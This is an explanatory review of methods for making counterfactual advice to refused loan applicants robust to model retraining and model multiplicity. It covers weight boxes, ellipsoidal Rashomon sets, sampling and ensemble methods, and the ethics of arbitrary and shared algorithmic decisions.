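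Their search methods, called T-Rex, look for advice whose relaxed stability reaches a chosen threshold. T-Rex:I starts from any generator's advice and moves it in the direction that raises the stability fastest. T-Rex:NN goes through the accepted training points, nearest first, until one reaches the threshold. A later version, T-Rex:Hybrid, searches within a generative model of the data to keep the advice realistic. The table gives results for the first two on networks trained with new seeds, with distance as the sum of the changes to all features:

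| Method | HELOC: distance | HELOC: valid | German credit: distance | German credit: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest acceptable input | 0.40 | 38.8% | 1.42 | 58.8% |
| T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 98.2% | 4.81 | 98.0% |
| SNS | 1.20 | 98.0% | 5.71 | 97.5% |
| ROAR | 1.69 | 92.6% | 7.63 | 96.3% |
| Nearest accepted training point | 1.91 | 51.1% | 7.05 | 95.3% |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 84.0% | 10.13 | 100% |

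T-Rex:I matched SNS at a slightly shorter distance. These tests used new seeds, the kind of change on which AP-Delta-S did worst, so the relaxed measure is a useful guide to which advice stays valid after retraining. But the evidence for it is empirical, and Hamman and colleagues chose the thresholds to give high validity.

### Why neither kind of change contains the other

Marzari and colleagues prove that advice with a guarantee for naturally occurring model changes isn't necessarily safe over a weight box, because the box can include changes that don't occur naturally. They also prove that being safe over the box doesn't ensure that advice has the guarantee for naturally occurring changes.

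Their first example is a network with two hidden units that computes

w_5 max(0, w_1x_1 + w_3x_2) + w_6 max(0, w_2x_1 + w_4x_2),

with weights w_1 to w_6 of 1, 0, 0, 0.6, 1 and −1. At (1, 0.8) it outputs 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. Let each weight vary independently and uniformly within 0.3 of its value. The sum entering the first unit is always positive, so that unit still contributes 1 on average. The sum entering the second averages 0.48, but it can fall to −0.06, and the ReLU turns negative sums into zero. This raises the unit's average to 0.480125, so the network's average output is 0.519875. (The paper says that the average is above 0.52, but the proof needs only a difference.) The average score has changed, so random changes within the box are not naturally occurring.

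The difference is tiny in this example but can be larger in practice. Marzari and colleagues sampled models around three trained networks and compared their scores at the recommended inputs with the original scores. The scores differed on average by 0.008 to 0.034 at a radius of 0.05, and by 0.087 to 0.207 at a radius of 0.3.

For the other direction, they describe a network with a single parameter that can grow without limit while the output stays the same on all the data. But the output changes for larger inputs, and the definition of Hamman and colleagues covers every input. Rescaling a hidden unit, as described earlier, avoids this problem because every score stays the same. The change is therefore naturally occurring, but the weights can leave any box.

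A bank therefore has to choose a guarantee that fits how it retrains its models. In *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025) prove that exact checking is also hard for naturally occurring changes. They also run AP-Delta-S on transformers for tabular data, which are much larger than the networks used in earlier work on robust explanations.

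### Sampling retrained models directly

BetaRCE, the method introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, avoids assumptions about weights or average scores by sampling from the bank's own training process. The bank lists the changes it expects, such as new seeds, resampled data or different layer sizes, and trains 32 models with such changes. BetaRCE represents the unknown share of models that accept with a beta distribution, which it updates with each model's result. The advice passes if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the share is 0.9 or higher, which in practice requires all 32 models to accept. If the advice fails, BetaRCE searches outwards from it for a nearby input that passes.

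With this target, the advice on the Diabetes dataset was valid on 97.5 per cent of new models with different architectures, 93.7 per cent of those trained on resampled data and 90.2 per cent of those with new seeds. On HELOC the figures were 93.5, 88.0 and 90.2 per cent. The paper attributes the one shortfall, the 88.0 per cent, to the 5 per cent chance of error that the test allows. The search may also contribute, because it checks many candidates against the same 32 models and can stop at one that passes by luck. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of change that the bank left off its list, although in tests these omissions lowered validity by at most about four percentage points.

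The bank can use the same 32 models for every applicant, so this level of assurance takes a modest amount of computation. To match the 99.5 per cent share and 99.9 per cent confidence of AP-Delta-S, the bank would have to train 1,379 networks. Sampling weights takes much less computation than retraining, but it draws models that the bank would never train.

Other recent methods model the change in the data that leads to a new model. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* samples shifts in the data within a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far the records would have to move, on average, to turn the old data into the new. The bank then has to estimate how far its data may drift instead of how far its model's weights may move. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) starts from a probability distribution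 over the weights and bounds how much the probability of the desired decision can change when new data update that distribution. The bound is tighter for smaller updates, so this method too works best for gradual change.

### Many applicants and one new model

Each of these guarantees covers one piece of advice, but everyone who returns after retraining faces the same new model. Suppose 1,000 applicants each follow advice that 99.5 per cent of future models would accept. On average, five will be refused. The refusals could be spread across many models, or one model in 200 could refuse all 1,000 applicants. By adding up the individual risks, we can guarantee at most ten applicants a 95 per cent chance that the new model will accept them all. A worst-case certificate avoids this problem because every model in the box accepts everyone who follows certified advice.

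The bank can correct for this by testing all its outstanding advice together. After finalising the advice, it would draw a fresh sample of models and count a model as accepting only if it accepts every applicant. The same calculation then applies to the whole group. If all 1,379 sampled models accept every applicant, the bank can be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.5 per cent of models drawn the same way would too.

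## Covering all equally accurate models instead of all nearby ones

A box around the current model's weights can include models too inaccurate for any bank to use, and it can miss equally accurate models whose weights are far away. To guarantee that no equally accurate model would reject an applicant, a certificate must cover the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within ε of the lowest.

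*ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2025) approximates the set of equally accurate models with an ellipsoid, which extends further in directions where changing the weights affects the fit less. For a linear model, one formula gives the worst score over the ellipsoid, so the check doesn't require solving a MILP.

### The worst score over an ellipsoid

At the weights with the lowest loss, θ_best, the gradient is zero. A small change e to the weights therefore raises the loss by about

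½ eᵀHe,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. For two weights, eᵀHe is H_11 e_1² + 2H_12 e_1e_2 + H_22 e_2². The ellipsoid contains every change for which ½ eᵀHe ≤ ε.

In logistic regression, each record i adds p_i(1 − p_i)x_ix_iᵀ to the Hessian, where p_i is the score the model gives the record. The loss is an average over the n records, so the Hessian must be an average too:

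H = (1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)x_ix_iᵀ + λI.

The last term comes from the penalty on large weights. The paper's main text leaves out the 1/n, which would make the ellipsoid too narrow by a factor of up to √n. With 10,000 records, a certificate would cover only changes about a hundredth of the intended size. The algorithm in the appendix includes the 1/n, so the mistake is probably only in the formula in the main text.

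A change e alters the score at x by e·x. To find the largest fall, let v = H^½e, where H^½ is the matrix whose square is H. This turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, ‖v‖_2 ≤ √(2ε), and the change in score becomes v·(H^(−½)x). For a v of limited length, this product is lowest when v points directly away from H^(−½)x, and it then equals −√(2ε) times the length of that vector. The squared length is xᵀH⁻¹x, so

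z_min = θ_best·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

Suppose a model has two weights, with H_11 = H_22 = 1, H_12 = 0.9 and 2ε = 0.01. The high value of H_12 means that the two features tend to rise and fall together in the data, as income and credit limit might. Raising both weights changes most people's scores and quickly damages the fit. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has little effect on most people. In this example

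xᵀH⁻¹x = (x_1² + x_2² − 1.8x_1x_2)/0.19,

which is 1.05 at (1, 1) and 20 at (1, −1). The table compares the largest falls in score over the ellipsoid with those over two boxes:

| Input | Ellipsoid | Smallest box around it | Largest box inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.103 | 0.459 | 0.103 |
| (1, −1) | 0.447 | 0.459 | 0.103 |

The smallest box that contains the ellipsoid has a radius of 0.229. At the corner where both weights rise by that much, the loss rises by 20 times the tolerance ε. The loss rises equally at the opposite corner, where the score at (1, 1) falls by 0.459, more than four times the most that equally accurate models can lower it. Shrinking the radius to 0.051 removes every inaccurate model, but models in the smaller box can lower the score at (1, −1) by only 0.103, while equally accurate models can lower it by 0.447.

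No radius fixes both problems, and a cautious choice requires a larger change from the applicant. Take the earlier logistic regression with weights (−1, 1) and the refused applicant at (0.7, 0.5), and suppose the model's loss has this Hessian. If she changes only her first feature, she must lower it by 0.2 to satisfy the present model, by 0.25 to satisfy every model in the ellipsoid, and by 0.387 to satisfy every model in the smallest box around the ellipsoid.

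Accurate models disagree most about people who are unlike the data, such as someone with a high income and a very low credit limit. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for inputs of a given length, the allowance for disagreement is smallest along the direction in which the loss curves most, which is (1, 1) in this example. They take this to mean that robust advice points to influential features. However, the allowance depends on the applicant's final feature values, regardless of which ones she changed.

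### Units, hidden layers and the search for advice

The ellipsoid also removes the dependence on units. When a bank rescales a feature and adjusts its weight to match, H changes but xᵀH⁻¹x stays the same. This invariance is exact only without the penalty term λI, which applies equally to all weights regardless of their units.

For a neural network, ElliCE keeps every hidden layer fixed and lets only the output weights vary, so the last layer's hidden values h replace x in the formula. Rescaling a hidden unit causes no problem, because h and H change together. Turbal and colleagues prove that rescaling does cause a problem for a box with one radius for all weights. In a two-layer network with a negative output bias, the radius must stay below the size of the output weights, or the box will contain a network that refuses everyone. Rescaling can make those weights so small that the first-layer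 changes allowed by such a radius barely affect the score. Using a separate radius for each layer would reduce the problem.

ElliCE looks for the nearest input whose worst score reaches the threshold. For a linear model, the inputs that pass form a convex set, so the nearest one by straight-line distance is unique, and two slightly different applicants get advice that differs no more than they do. These guarantees don't extend to networks, because hidden layers can make the set non-convex. ElliCE can search freely by gradient descent, or it can calculate the worst score of every training point and return the nearest that passes, much as RNCE does with interval bounds. The bank can also hold features such as age constant. On German Credit, the closest robust advice for one applicant included becoming ten years older. With age held constant, ElliCE advised borrowing about 7,100 Deutschmarks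 instead of 10,100, over 35 months instead of 48.

### What the ellipsoid misses

An ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre, while the true Rashomon set of a logistic model usually isn't. The simplest example is a model with only a bias, trained on data in which 10 per cent of people have the good outcome. The best bias is −2.20. With a tolerance of 0.05, the ellipsoid lets the bias fall by 1.05, but it could fall by 1.24 before the loss rose by more than the tolerance. A certificate over the ellipsoid could therefore be false for some equally accurate models. If 90 per cent of people had the good outcome, the ellipsoid would still allow a fall of 1.05 but the true set only 0.93, so the error would be on the safe side.

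For neural networks, a more serious limit is that the set varies only the output layer. A network trained from a new seed has different hidden layers, so it lies outside the set even if its accuracy is identical. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis captures local rather than global multiplicity. Advice with a large margin may still work on a network outside the set, but this has to be tested.

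The bank must also choose ε. Turbal and colleagues suggest a loss 10 per cent above the present model's, or a tolerance that includes models within 5 percentage points of its accuracy. A tolerance in loss is easier to explain to a regulator than a radius in weight space, but the tolerance can be so large that no advice exists. In a linear model without a bias, this happens once the ellipsoid contains the model with all weights zero, because that model gives every applicant the same score.

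### ElliCE against interval certificates

Turbal and colleagues compared ElliCE with interval abstraction, the MILP check over a weight box, on networks for five datasets. They tested each piece of advice on three groups of models whose loss was at most 10 per cent above the original's. They made the first group by retraining with new seeds, the second by adding random noise to the weights, and the third by pushing the weights in harmful directions until the loss reached the limit. They counted advice as robust only if following it led to the desired prediction from every model in a group.

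Each method picked the nearest training point that passed its own check. The researchers tuned ε and the box's radius separately for each kind of test, so the comparison shows which method is more robust at a given distance.

| Dataset | Test models | ElliCE: robust | ElliCE: distance | Interval: robust | Interval: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | retrained | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 4.00 |
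| FICO | random noise | 100% | 4.91 | 100% | 5.67 |
| FICO | adversarial | 100% | 5.06 | 96% | 5.70 |
| German credit | retrained | 100% | 3.48 | 98% | 3.45 |
| German credit | random noise | 100% | 4.32 | 99% | 4.00 |
| German credit | adversarial | 100% | 4.00 | 100% | 3.99 |
| Australian credit | adversarial | 95% | 2.51 | 100% | 3.29 |
| COMPAS | adversarial | 43% | 1.79 | 78% | 2.31 |

On FICO, another name for the HELOC data, ElliCE's advice was 11 to 13 per cent closer and at least as robust. On German credit there was little difference. On these two datasets, interval abstraction's advice was more robust to adversarial changes but further away.

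The COMPAS result depends on the small constant that ElliCE adds to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. Raising this constant from 0.001 to 0.1 increased robustness from 43 to almost 100 per cent, at a distance of 1.99. With the smaller constant, the ellipsoid is probably so long in the flat directions that it no longer describes accurate models.

ElliCE's advantage was much greater for logistic regression, where the ellipsoid covers all the weights. Under adversarial changes on FICO, all of ElliCE's advice was robust, compared with less than 1 per cent of the interval method's. The interval method's advice was much closer to the original inputs, at a distance of 3.74 against 5.46 for ElliCE, so its tuned radius was evidently too small for these changes.

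Retraining was the easiest test for networks. Turbal and colleagues note that networks retrained with new seeds are often less varied than the full Rashomon set, and that a small ε is often enough to cover them. The ellipsoid adds little robustness for a bank that worries only about its next routine update, though it may let the bank recommend smaller changes.

On neural networks, ElliCE was 36 to 685 times as fast as interval abstraction, taking 1.8 seconds instead of 242 on FICO. For logistic regression it was only 6 to 14 times as fast, so most of the time saved on networks comes from not solving mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) for the hidden layers.

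### Lists of models that need not be similar

Both the box and the ellipsoid surround one model. A bank that has trained several good candidates, perhaps with different architectures, can instead list them and look for advice that works under all of them. The bank can easily check a given piece of advice by running it through every model, but finding such advice is hard.

Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, turn this search into a question about a single network. For models with the same architecture, they place the networks side by side, feed them the same input and add a few layers that combine their decisions. Let r_j be the lead of refusal over approval in network j. The extra layers compute

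z_j = max(0, r_j) and y_j = max(0, 1 − z_j),

and output v = 1 minus the average of the y_j. If no network prefers refusal, every z_j is 0, every y_j is 1 and v is 0. If three networks have leads of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, the y_j are 1, 1 and 0.7, and v is 0.1, which reveals that one of them refuses. A second set of outputs, |r_j|, detects ties.

Existing tools for verifying networks can then search for an input with v = 0 and no ties. Apart from blocks of zero weights, the product network grows linearly with the number of models. Deciding whether common advice exists within a given distance is NP-complete, and Leofante and colleagues prove the same for any models that compute piecewise-linear functions.

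The experiments used a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that requires every network to accept the counterfactual. It found the nearest such counterfactual for every input tested, with two to five networks on each of three datasets. Going from two networks to five raised the average distance from 0.35 to 0.36 on German credit data, from 0.90 to 1.09 on diabetes data and from 0.37 to 0.57 on air pollution data. A search over 50 networks took about 12 seconds per input, but each network had only 20 hidden units.

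The method requires all the models to reject the original application. On the air pollution data, where the networks were only 52 per cent accurate, all five gave the same decision on just 22 inputs. They disagreed on the other inputs before anyone asked for a counterfactual explanation.

### When no single change satisfies every model

There may be no advice that works for every model, either because the models accept no input in common or because the inputs they all accept are further away than the applicant can go. Fixed features such as age make both problems more likely.

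High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the models' acceptances overlap. Suppose half the people in the data are good risks, and each model accepts half of all applicants and is 75 per cent accurate. Each model then wrongly refuses a quarter of the good risks. Any two such models must have at least half of the good risks among the people they both accept. But four models could each refuse a different quarter, leaving no good risk whom all four accept. If all four didn't accept any of the same bad risks either, nobody in the data would satisfy them all. Real models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes, so the overlap is usually larger.

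Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, respond by dropping the requirement that all the models agree. They consider a bank that decides with several models and has one counterfactual explanation from each. Majority voting settles the decision but not which explanation to give. In their example, models 1, 2 and 3 refuse an applicant while 4 and 5 accept her. Model 2 would still refuse her if she followed the explanation from model 1 or 3, and model 1 would still refuse her if she followed the one from model 2, so none of the three explanations works for the whole majority.

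Their method chooses models and explanations together, using a formal theory of argumentation. A model and its explanation support each other. Two models attack each other if they decide the case differently, and a model and an explanation attack each other if the explanation fails on that model. The bank may also rank the models, for example by accuracy or simplicity, and a lower-ranked model can't attack a higher-ranked one. The method then selects the largest set that has no internal conflicts and answers every attack from outside.

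Without a ranking, models 1 and 3 and their explanations form such a set, because each model's explanation is also valid under the other. Models 4 and 5 and their explanations form another of the same size, and the software breaks the tie in favour of the majority. With the ranking in the example, model 5 outranks model 3 and ties with model 2, so the set with models 4 and 5, which approve the loan, can defend itself against every attack, while the set with models 1 and 3 cannot. The applicant gets the loan although three of the five models refused it.

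Jiang and colleagues tested the method on sets of 10, 20 and 30 networks, with one explanation per network drawn from real data. When an explanation had to work for every model in the majority, up to 70 per cent of inputs had none. They chose only among the explanations they already had, so one that worked for all those models may still have existed. Argumentative ensembling always returned explanations valid for all the models it selected. With 30 networks and no ranking, its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of majority voting on two datasets, but on German credit it was 68.2 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for majority voting.

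The guarantee is narrower than the applicant may think because it covers only the selected models, and the method makes a new selection for each input. When she returns with her new features, the selection may include models that the guarantee did not cover. The bank could check this in advance by running the whole procedure on the recommended input.

### ORPM: playing against the hardest model

Another response is to limit how much the applicant can change and, within that limit, get as close as possible to acceptance by every model. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, November 2026) does this for any finite list of models, including lists that mix logistic regressions, neural networks and decision trees. Its method, ORPM, looks for the advice within the applicant's budget that minimises the largest loss over the list, where a model's loss is small if it gives the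 advice a high score.

ORPM treats the problem as a game between the advice and an adversary that spreads weight over the models. It starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

1. Find the affordable input with the lowest weighted average loss.
2. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η × its loss on that input), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The second step shifts weight toward the models with higher losses. For example, if two equally weighted models have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and η is 1, their new weights are 0.35 and 0.65.

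Let n be the number of models, T the number of rounds and B the largest possible loss. Jabbari proves that, with a suitable η, the total improvement still available to the two sides is at most

2B√(ln n / T) + the average error in step 1.

Doubling the list from 24 to 48 models raises the first term by only 10 per cent. But the bound shrinks slowly with more rounds. For 24 models and B = 1, it is 0.25 after 200 rounds, and reaching Jabbari's target of 0.005 would take about 500,000 rounds. Useful advice appeared much sooner. Outside one credit dataset, GMC, the share of applicants with advice that every model accepted was the same after 200 rounds as after 1,000 in 132 of 135 configurations.

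The guarantee also depends on the kind of model. If the loss is convex, as it is for logistic regression, the bank can average the inputs from all the rounds and give the applicant the result. Without convexity, the bound applies only to a random choice among those inputs. Suppose there are two allowed changes, each of which satisfies one model completely and fails completely on the other. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected loss of ½ on each model, and the game is at equilibrium. But the applicant has to follow one of them, and will then have a loss of 1 on one model. For neural networks, ORPM also uses a local search in step 1, and nobody has bounded the error of that search.

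#### Models outside the list

A certificate for a list covers nothing else, so Jabbari tested the advice on new models too. For logistic regression, he drew 24 models for the list and 50 new ones from an ellipsoid like ElliCE's, keeping only those that were accurate enough. The table shows the percentage of applicants whose advice every model accepted, with the budget in standard deviations of the features:

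| Dataset | Budget | ORPM: listed models | ORPM: new models | ElliCE: listed models | ElliCE: new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| German credit | 5 | 100 | 99.0 | 25.5 | 27.0 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| GMC | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.0 |

ElliCE tries to satisfy every model in the ellipsoid, which was probably impossible within the budget for most applicants on German credit. ORPM had the easier target of satisfying a list of models, and usually met it. But on GMC, satisfying 24 models gave no protection against 50 others. A higher score always reduces the loss, so for linear models ORPM tends to use the entire budget even when a smaller change would satisfy every listed model. At 50 standard deviations from the applicant's starting point, slight differences between the models' weights can reverse the decision.

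The nearest input that every listed model accepts can still fail on new models. Jabbari adapted the approach of Leofante and colleagues to find the nearest input that 12 neural networks all accept, then compared it with ORPM's advice on 50 more networks with new starting weights and different subsets of the features. On Polish bankruptcy data with a budget of 3, both methods gave advice that all 12 original networks accepted in 94 per cent of cases. All 50 new networks accepted ORPM's advice in 88 per cent of cases, but they never all accepted the nearest common input. That input lies on the boundary of at least one of the original networks, so it has the same weakness as the nearest acceptable input for a single model.

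#### The cost of one recommendation for all

Jabbari also measured how often refused applicants on German credit could satisfy every model with one change, within a budget of 2. For comparison, he calculated the share who could satisfy an individual model within that budget, averaged over the models, and the share who could satisfy every model if the change was allowed to differ from model to model.

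| Models | One model, on average | Every model, separate changes | Every model, one change | ORPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 logistic regressions | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% | 53.4% |

With logistic regression, most of the loss comes from applicants whom at least one model would refuse after any change within the budget. With the trees, nearly everyone could satisfy each tree separately, but for about 47 per cent of applicants no change within the budget satisfied all the trees together. ORPM almost always found a change that satisfied all the trees when one existed, so a better search could hardly help. A larger budget would help, since one change could satisfy all 12 trees for 91 per cent of applicants at a budget of 3 and for everyone at a budget of 5.

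Requiring one change to satisfy every model can disadvantage some groups more than others. On GMC with 12 trees and a budget of 1, people under 40 were less likely than older people to have a change within the budget. The gap averaged 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and rose to 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy all 12. A larger budget doesn't reliably narrow such gaps. With 24 logistic regressions, raising the budget from 5 to 10 reduced ORPM's gap on GMC from 36.7 to 19.6 points, but raising it from 1 to 2 on COMPAS increased the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points.

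## What a certificate settles about arbitrary individual decisions

An applicant refused by a bank may learn that an equally accurate model would have approved her. The bank could easily have trained that model instead, perhaps by using a different random seed. She can then ask what justifies the refusal, other than which model the bank happened to keep. Advice on what to change doesn't answer her, because she is objecting to the decision already made.

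### Counting the people who could complain

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, by Marx, Calmon and Ustun, defines two measures of how widespread such complaints could be. Both compare the model in use with competing models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single competing model would change.

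Suppose ten people apply for a loan and the bank uses model A. Models B and C are its only competitors. In the table, "yes" means that the person would repay, or that the model approves the loan.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Model A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
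| Model B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each model is wrong about two people, so all three are 80 per cent accurate. Model B reverses A's decisions on persons 4 and 6, and model C reverses those on persons 4 and 7. Discrepancy is therefore 20 per cent and ambiguity is 30 per cent.

The accuracy of the model in use limits discrepancy. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. That sum is at most twice the error rate of the model in use, plus ε. For the ten applicants, the limit is 40 per cent.

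Neither measure shows how contested an individual's own case is. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that are outvoted on her case. The ratio cannot exceed one half. It is one third for persons 4, 6 and 7 and zero for everyone else. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of models that decide her case differently, which is two thirds for the same three people. The paper suggests that disagreement among good models may indicate that the case is difficult.

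### How often good models disagree

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound data had only 546 training images and 156 test images, too few for the statistical test to distinguish networks whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that really were worse.

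A more accurate architecture reduced disagreement overall but introduced it on some images. A larger version of one network raised accuracy on the ultrasound images from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent and increased the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed by 12.8 percentage points. But 30.8 per cent of the images changed status, with about 22 per cent gaining full agreement and about 9 per cent losing it.

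The problem looks less severe in predictions of reoffending. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions in Catalan prisons since 2009. They trained 78 simple scoring systems on about 10,100 releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two systems agreed about 91 per cent of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent, although their weights differed considerably. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the decision boundary. Singh and Castillo required every system to treat groups similarly and to lower the risk score as a prisoner made progress, which probably excluded some systems that would have disagreed.

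Models disagree more often when they score people on a finer scale. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to rank applicants to a selective American university. They trained one on a single year of admissions data and the other on two years. The models performed similarly overall but placed 73.2 per cent of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking, with an average gap of 1.5 tenths. Many of these differences would vanish if the models gave only yes-or-no decisions.

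All these figures come from samples of models, and a sample can only underestimate ambiguity, because adding models never reduces the number of people whose decisions change. The size of the underestimate depends on what the researchers vary. On data about reoffending, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in their penalties on the weights, and found an ambiguity of 10 per cent. An exact search over all linear models with an error rate within one percentage point of the best gave 44 per cent. Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the training data as well as the settings. On a version of the same reoffending data, about 500 small decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from a complete list of more than two million near-optimal trees.

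### What each verdict tells the applicant

Retraining can show that a decision is ambiguous, but even a hundred retrained models that give the same result don't rule out another that would give a different one. A certificate that covers every equally accurate model can rule that out. If it certifies an applicant's refusal, none of those models would have approved her, so her complaint that the decision was arbitrary fails.

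A weight box leaves out many equally accurate models, so certifying a refusal over it shows only that slightly different versions of the present model would also have refused the applicant. Another equally accurate model might still have approved her. The ellipsoid of Turbal and colleagues comes closer to ruling that out, at least for logistic regression.

If the bank instead finds a model in the box that approves her, it must measure that model's accuracy before drawing any conclusion. If the model is as accurate as the one in use, her complaint is proved. If it is less accurate, her complaint is unresolved, since another approving model might be accurate enough. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether any model in the box approves her, she has even less evidence, because there may be no such model.

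For linear models, Marx and colleagues constrain accuracy directly rather than the weights. For each person, a mixed-integer program finds the most accurate linear model that reverses the decision about her. If that model's error rate is within ε of the best model's, the decision is ambiguous. In one case, the model in use predicted that a person would reoffend. The program found a model that predicted the opposite with the same error rates, 32.7 per cent in training and 33.4 per cent in testing, and changed less than half a per cent of all predictions.

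This example also shows why the complaint is weak when it covers every equally accurate model. If the class of models is flexible enough, the bank can change its present model to reverse one person's decision and leave everyone else's alone. With 10,000 records, that changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Every decision would then count as ambiguous, and no certificate could cover all equally accurate models. The complaint is stronger when it concerns models the bank might really have trained, and for those the conflict ratio is a better guide than whether any single model disagrees.

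For a restricted class of models, certificates and counterexamples can give upper and lower bounds on ambiguity, the share of decisions that at least one near-optimal model would reverse. Suppose a bank certifies 60 per cent of its decisions over a set that contains every near-optimal model, and finds near-optimal models that reverse another 10 per cent. Ambiguity then lies between 10 and 40 per cent, and tighter certification bounds or further searching would narrow the range.

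### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Critics of arbitrary decisions argue that people are entitled to a decision that depends on facts about them. Lockfisch and colleagues apply this argument to medicine, where patients have a right to informed consent. A patient can't meaningfully consent to a treatment whose rationale would have been different under another random seed. Singh and Castillo add that prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they can't show that an equally valid rule would have treated them better.

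The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree. As Lockfisch and colleagues summarise their view, an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral problem unless some other right makes arbitrariness matter. Every workable lending rule refuses some people who would have repaid, and an applicant refused by one bank can try another that uses a different rule. Creel and Hellman are concerned about many institutions using the same algorithm, because they would all make the same mistake about the same person.

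Suppose half of the models that lenders might plausibly train would refuse an applicant. The chance that five lenders all refuse her is 1 in 32 if they train their models independently, but 1 in 2 if they all buy the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the first mathematical definition of this kind of repeated exclusion. The paper includes the caveat that some people deserve to be refused everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

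Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm can change who is excluded without excluding more people. If two firms fill one job each from the same three candidates, one candidate is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. When nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate's chance of being left out is also one in three either way, since it happens in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings.

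They concede that this changes if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, because firms using different algorithms then hire more people in total. Lending is closer to this case, since a bank can approve every applicant who scores above its threshold. But some of the extra borrowers may default. If three lenders used models A, B and C, persons 4, 6 and 7 could each borrow from at least one of them, although the lender using A would refuse all three. Only person 4 would repay.

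A certificate showing that all equally accurate models would refuse an applicant counters the charge that the decision was arbitrary, but it also means that every lender using one of those models would refuse the same applicant. Where this shared exclusion is a greater concern than arbitrariness, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) recommends some controlled variety among models, though it also reports that people subject to automated decisions strongly dislike deliberate randomness.

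Having several near-optimal models also helps the institution. Hsu and colleagues point out that a bank can then replace a model when an audit finds a fault, without retraining, although disclosing more models reveals more about the training data. A bank can also search among equally accurate models for one that treats groups more evenly. Singh and Castillo searched among models within 1 per cent of their best objective and brought the largest gap in error rates between groups to 5 percentage points on the test data, a slight improvement on the gap of about 6 points in the scoring systems they started from. On the data that Marx and colleagues studied, choosing the fairest models still left 102 candidates, so adding a second criterion such as fairness may not settle which model to use.

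Stability limits how much this search can achieve. If a bank could certify every decision over the whole Rashomon set, every model in the set would make the same decisions, and none could be fairer than another. The search can therefore improve fairness only by changing uncertified decisions.

### Certified decisions that are still wrong

Person 5 in the table would repay, but all three models reject her. Her rejection is wrong even though it is perfectly stable, with a conflict ratio of zero. She has more reason to complain than person 7, whose rejection depends on the choice of model but is correct.

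Models can often agree on a wrong prediction. Singh and Castillo's individual scoring systems were wrong about 35 per cent of the people in the test data. If two models each have that error rate and agree 91 per cent of the time, exactly one is wrong in 9 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 30.5 per cent, so about a third of the predictions they agree on are wrong. Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to models making largely the same errors. If 78 such models made their errors as differently as possible, two of them would agree only about 54 per cent of the time.

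Lockfisch and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-ray diagnosis, where networks in a group sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis. Training more networks of the same kind can't expose these errors, because those networks learn the same misleading pattern.

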